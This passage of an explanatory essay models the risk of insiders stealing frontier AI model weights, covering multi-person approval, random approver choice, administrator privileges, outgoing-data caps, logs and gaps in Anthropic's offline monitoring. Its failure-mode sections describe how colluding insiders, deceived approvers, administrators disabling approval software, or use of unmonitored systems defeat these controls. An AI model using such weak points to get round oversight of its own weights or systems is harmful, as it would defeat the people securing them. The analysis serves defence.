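When np is small, this is close to (np)²/2, because a pool of n people contains about n²/2 pairs and the chance that both members of a given pair are compromised is p². The table uses p = 1 in 1,000, which is close to the rate at Los Alamos.

| People with access | At least one compromised | At least two compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.02% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.12% |
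| 100 | 9.5% | 0.46% |
| 500 | 39% | 9.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |

Cutting the number of people with access from 100 to 50 roughly halves the chance of one compromised insider and reduces the chance of two to about a quarter. So a company that requires multi-person approval gains more from cutting access than a company where one person can act alone.

A company with 500 people in the pool and no approval rule has a 39% risk. Adding the rule alone lowers it to 9%, and cutting the pool to 50 people alone lowers it to 4.9%. Doing both lowers it to 0.12%, which is below the 1.1% that would remain if each measure divided the risk by the same factor as it does alone. With the pool still at 500, requiring three people instead of two would lower the risk from 9% to 1.4%, but would slow the process.

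The company can reduce the risk further by having software pick each approver at random. The table assumes that two compromised people can always arrange to handle the same request. With random selection, the chance that a request goes to a compromised approver is only about p, however large the pool is. In a pool of 500 with p at 1 in 1,000, an average of 0.5 people become compromised each year. If each of them made ten requests, the yearly chance that at least one request reached a compromised approver would be about 0.5%, compared with 9% if they could choose their approvers.

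A company could instead reserve approval for a few people. With ten approvers and 490 others who can only make requests, a theft needs a compromised person in each group, and the chance of that is about 0.4%. But an attacker then knows which ten people to study.

### How the rule can fail

The 9% and the 0.12% include only people who become compromised in the same year. They understate the risk under this rule, because a spy can stay in place until a second one appears. If spies stay for five years on average, that multiplies the yearly rate by about five, and the chance of finding two in a pool of 50 rises to 2.6%, more than 20 times the figure in the table.

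Two compromised people are also of little use to each other unless they serve the same party. Someone working for a foreign government is unlikely to trust a colleague who wants to publish the weights, even if they find each other. If compromised people are spread evenly and independently among four unconnected parties, the chance that a pool of 500 includes two who serve the same party is about 3%, compared with 9% if they all serve one party. But an intelligence service that knows about the approval rule has a strong reason to recruit two people, and friends or relatives who act together defeat the rule immediately.

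A thief may not need a second thief at all. An honest approver who sees dozens of routine requests a day might consent to one more if the reason looks plausible. If e is the chance that this happens, and the thief tries once, the risk of theft is roughly:

npe + (np)²/2

With 50 people, p at 1 in 1,000 and e at 5%, the possibility of a deceived approver triples the risk, adding 0.24 percentage points to the 0.12% from two compromised insiders. In a pool of 500, deception adds only about 1.5 points to the 9%. The smaller the pool, the more the remaining risk depends on how carefully people read what they approve. Once the pool is small, shrinking it further reduces the risk only in proportion to its size, as it did without the rule. A company could estimate e by mixing fake requests in with the real ones.

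Administrators are the other weak point, because somebody has to run the approval software. If five of the 50 people can switch it off or edit its records, each of them can act alone. With p at 1 in 1,000, the chance that at least one of the five is compromised is 0.5%, which is four times the chance of finding two compromised people among all 50. Removing nine-tenths of the other employees would barely change the total. The company has to apply the rule to the administrators too, for instance by requiring a second person to review every change to the approval system. Anthropic's 2024 plans included mandatory code review and security team review of infrastructure changes.

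### Limits on outgoing data, and logs

Companies can also make theft harder for someone who already has access. They can cap how much data leaves the systems that hold the weights, block unusual transfers, and log who opens the files. Anthropic planned to leave fake model weights where only an intruder would look for them.

These measures lower the chance that an attempted theft succeeds, but they don't change p. In the earlier illustration, a pool of 500 had a 0.5% yearly risk of theft. If better controls cut the share of attempts that succeed from a fifth to a fiftieth, that risk falls to 0.05%. The chance that the pool gains a compromised insider stays at 4.9%. That person can still pass on techniques, name colleagues who might be open to a bribe, or wait until somebody relaxes the controls for an urgent project.

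Logs help most when copying is slow. Suppose staff review each day's activity the next morning and have a 20% chance of noticing any theft. If the whole copy leaves in one day, they have one chance to notice, and by then it is too late to stop it. If a cap on outgoing data stretches the copying over ten days, the chance that they notice rises to 89%, and they will probably do so before the copy is complete. The 89% figure assumes that each review is an independent chance to notice, which may not hold if the thief's traffic looks equally ordinary every day.

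None of this works where activity isn't monitored. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the report of the same name, notes that Anthropic's offline monitoring, which reviews activity afterward, did not yet cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company then extended this monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier AI agents. An insider who knew which uses were still unmonitored would choose one.
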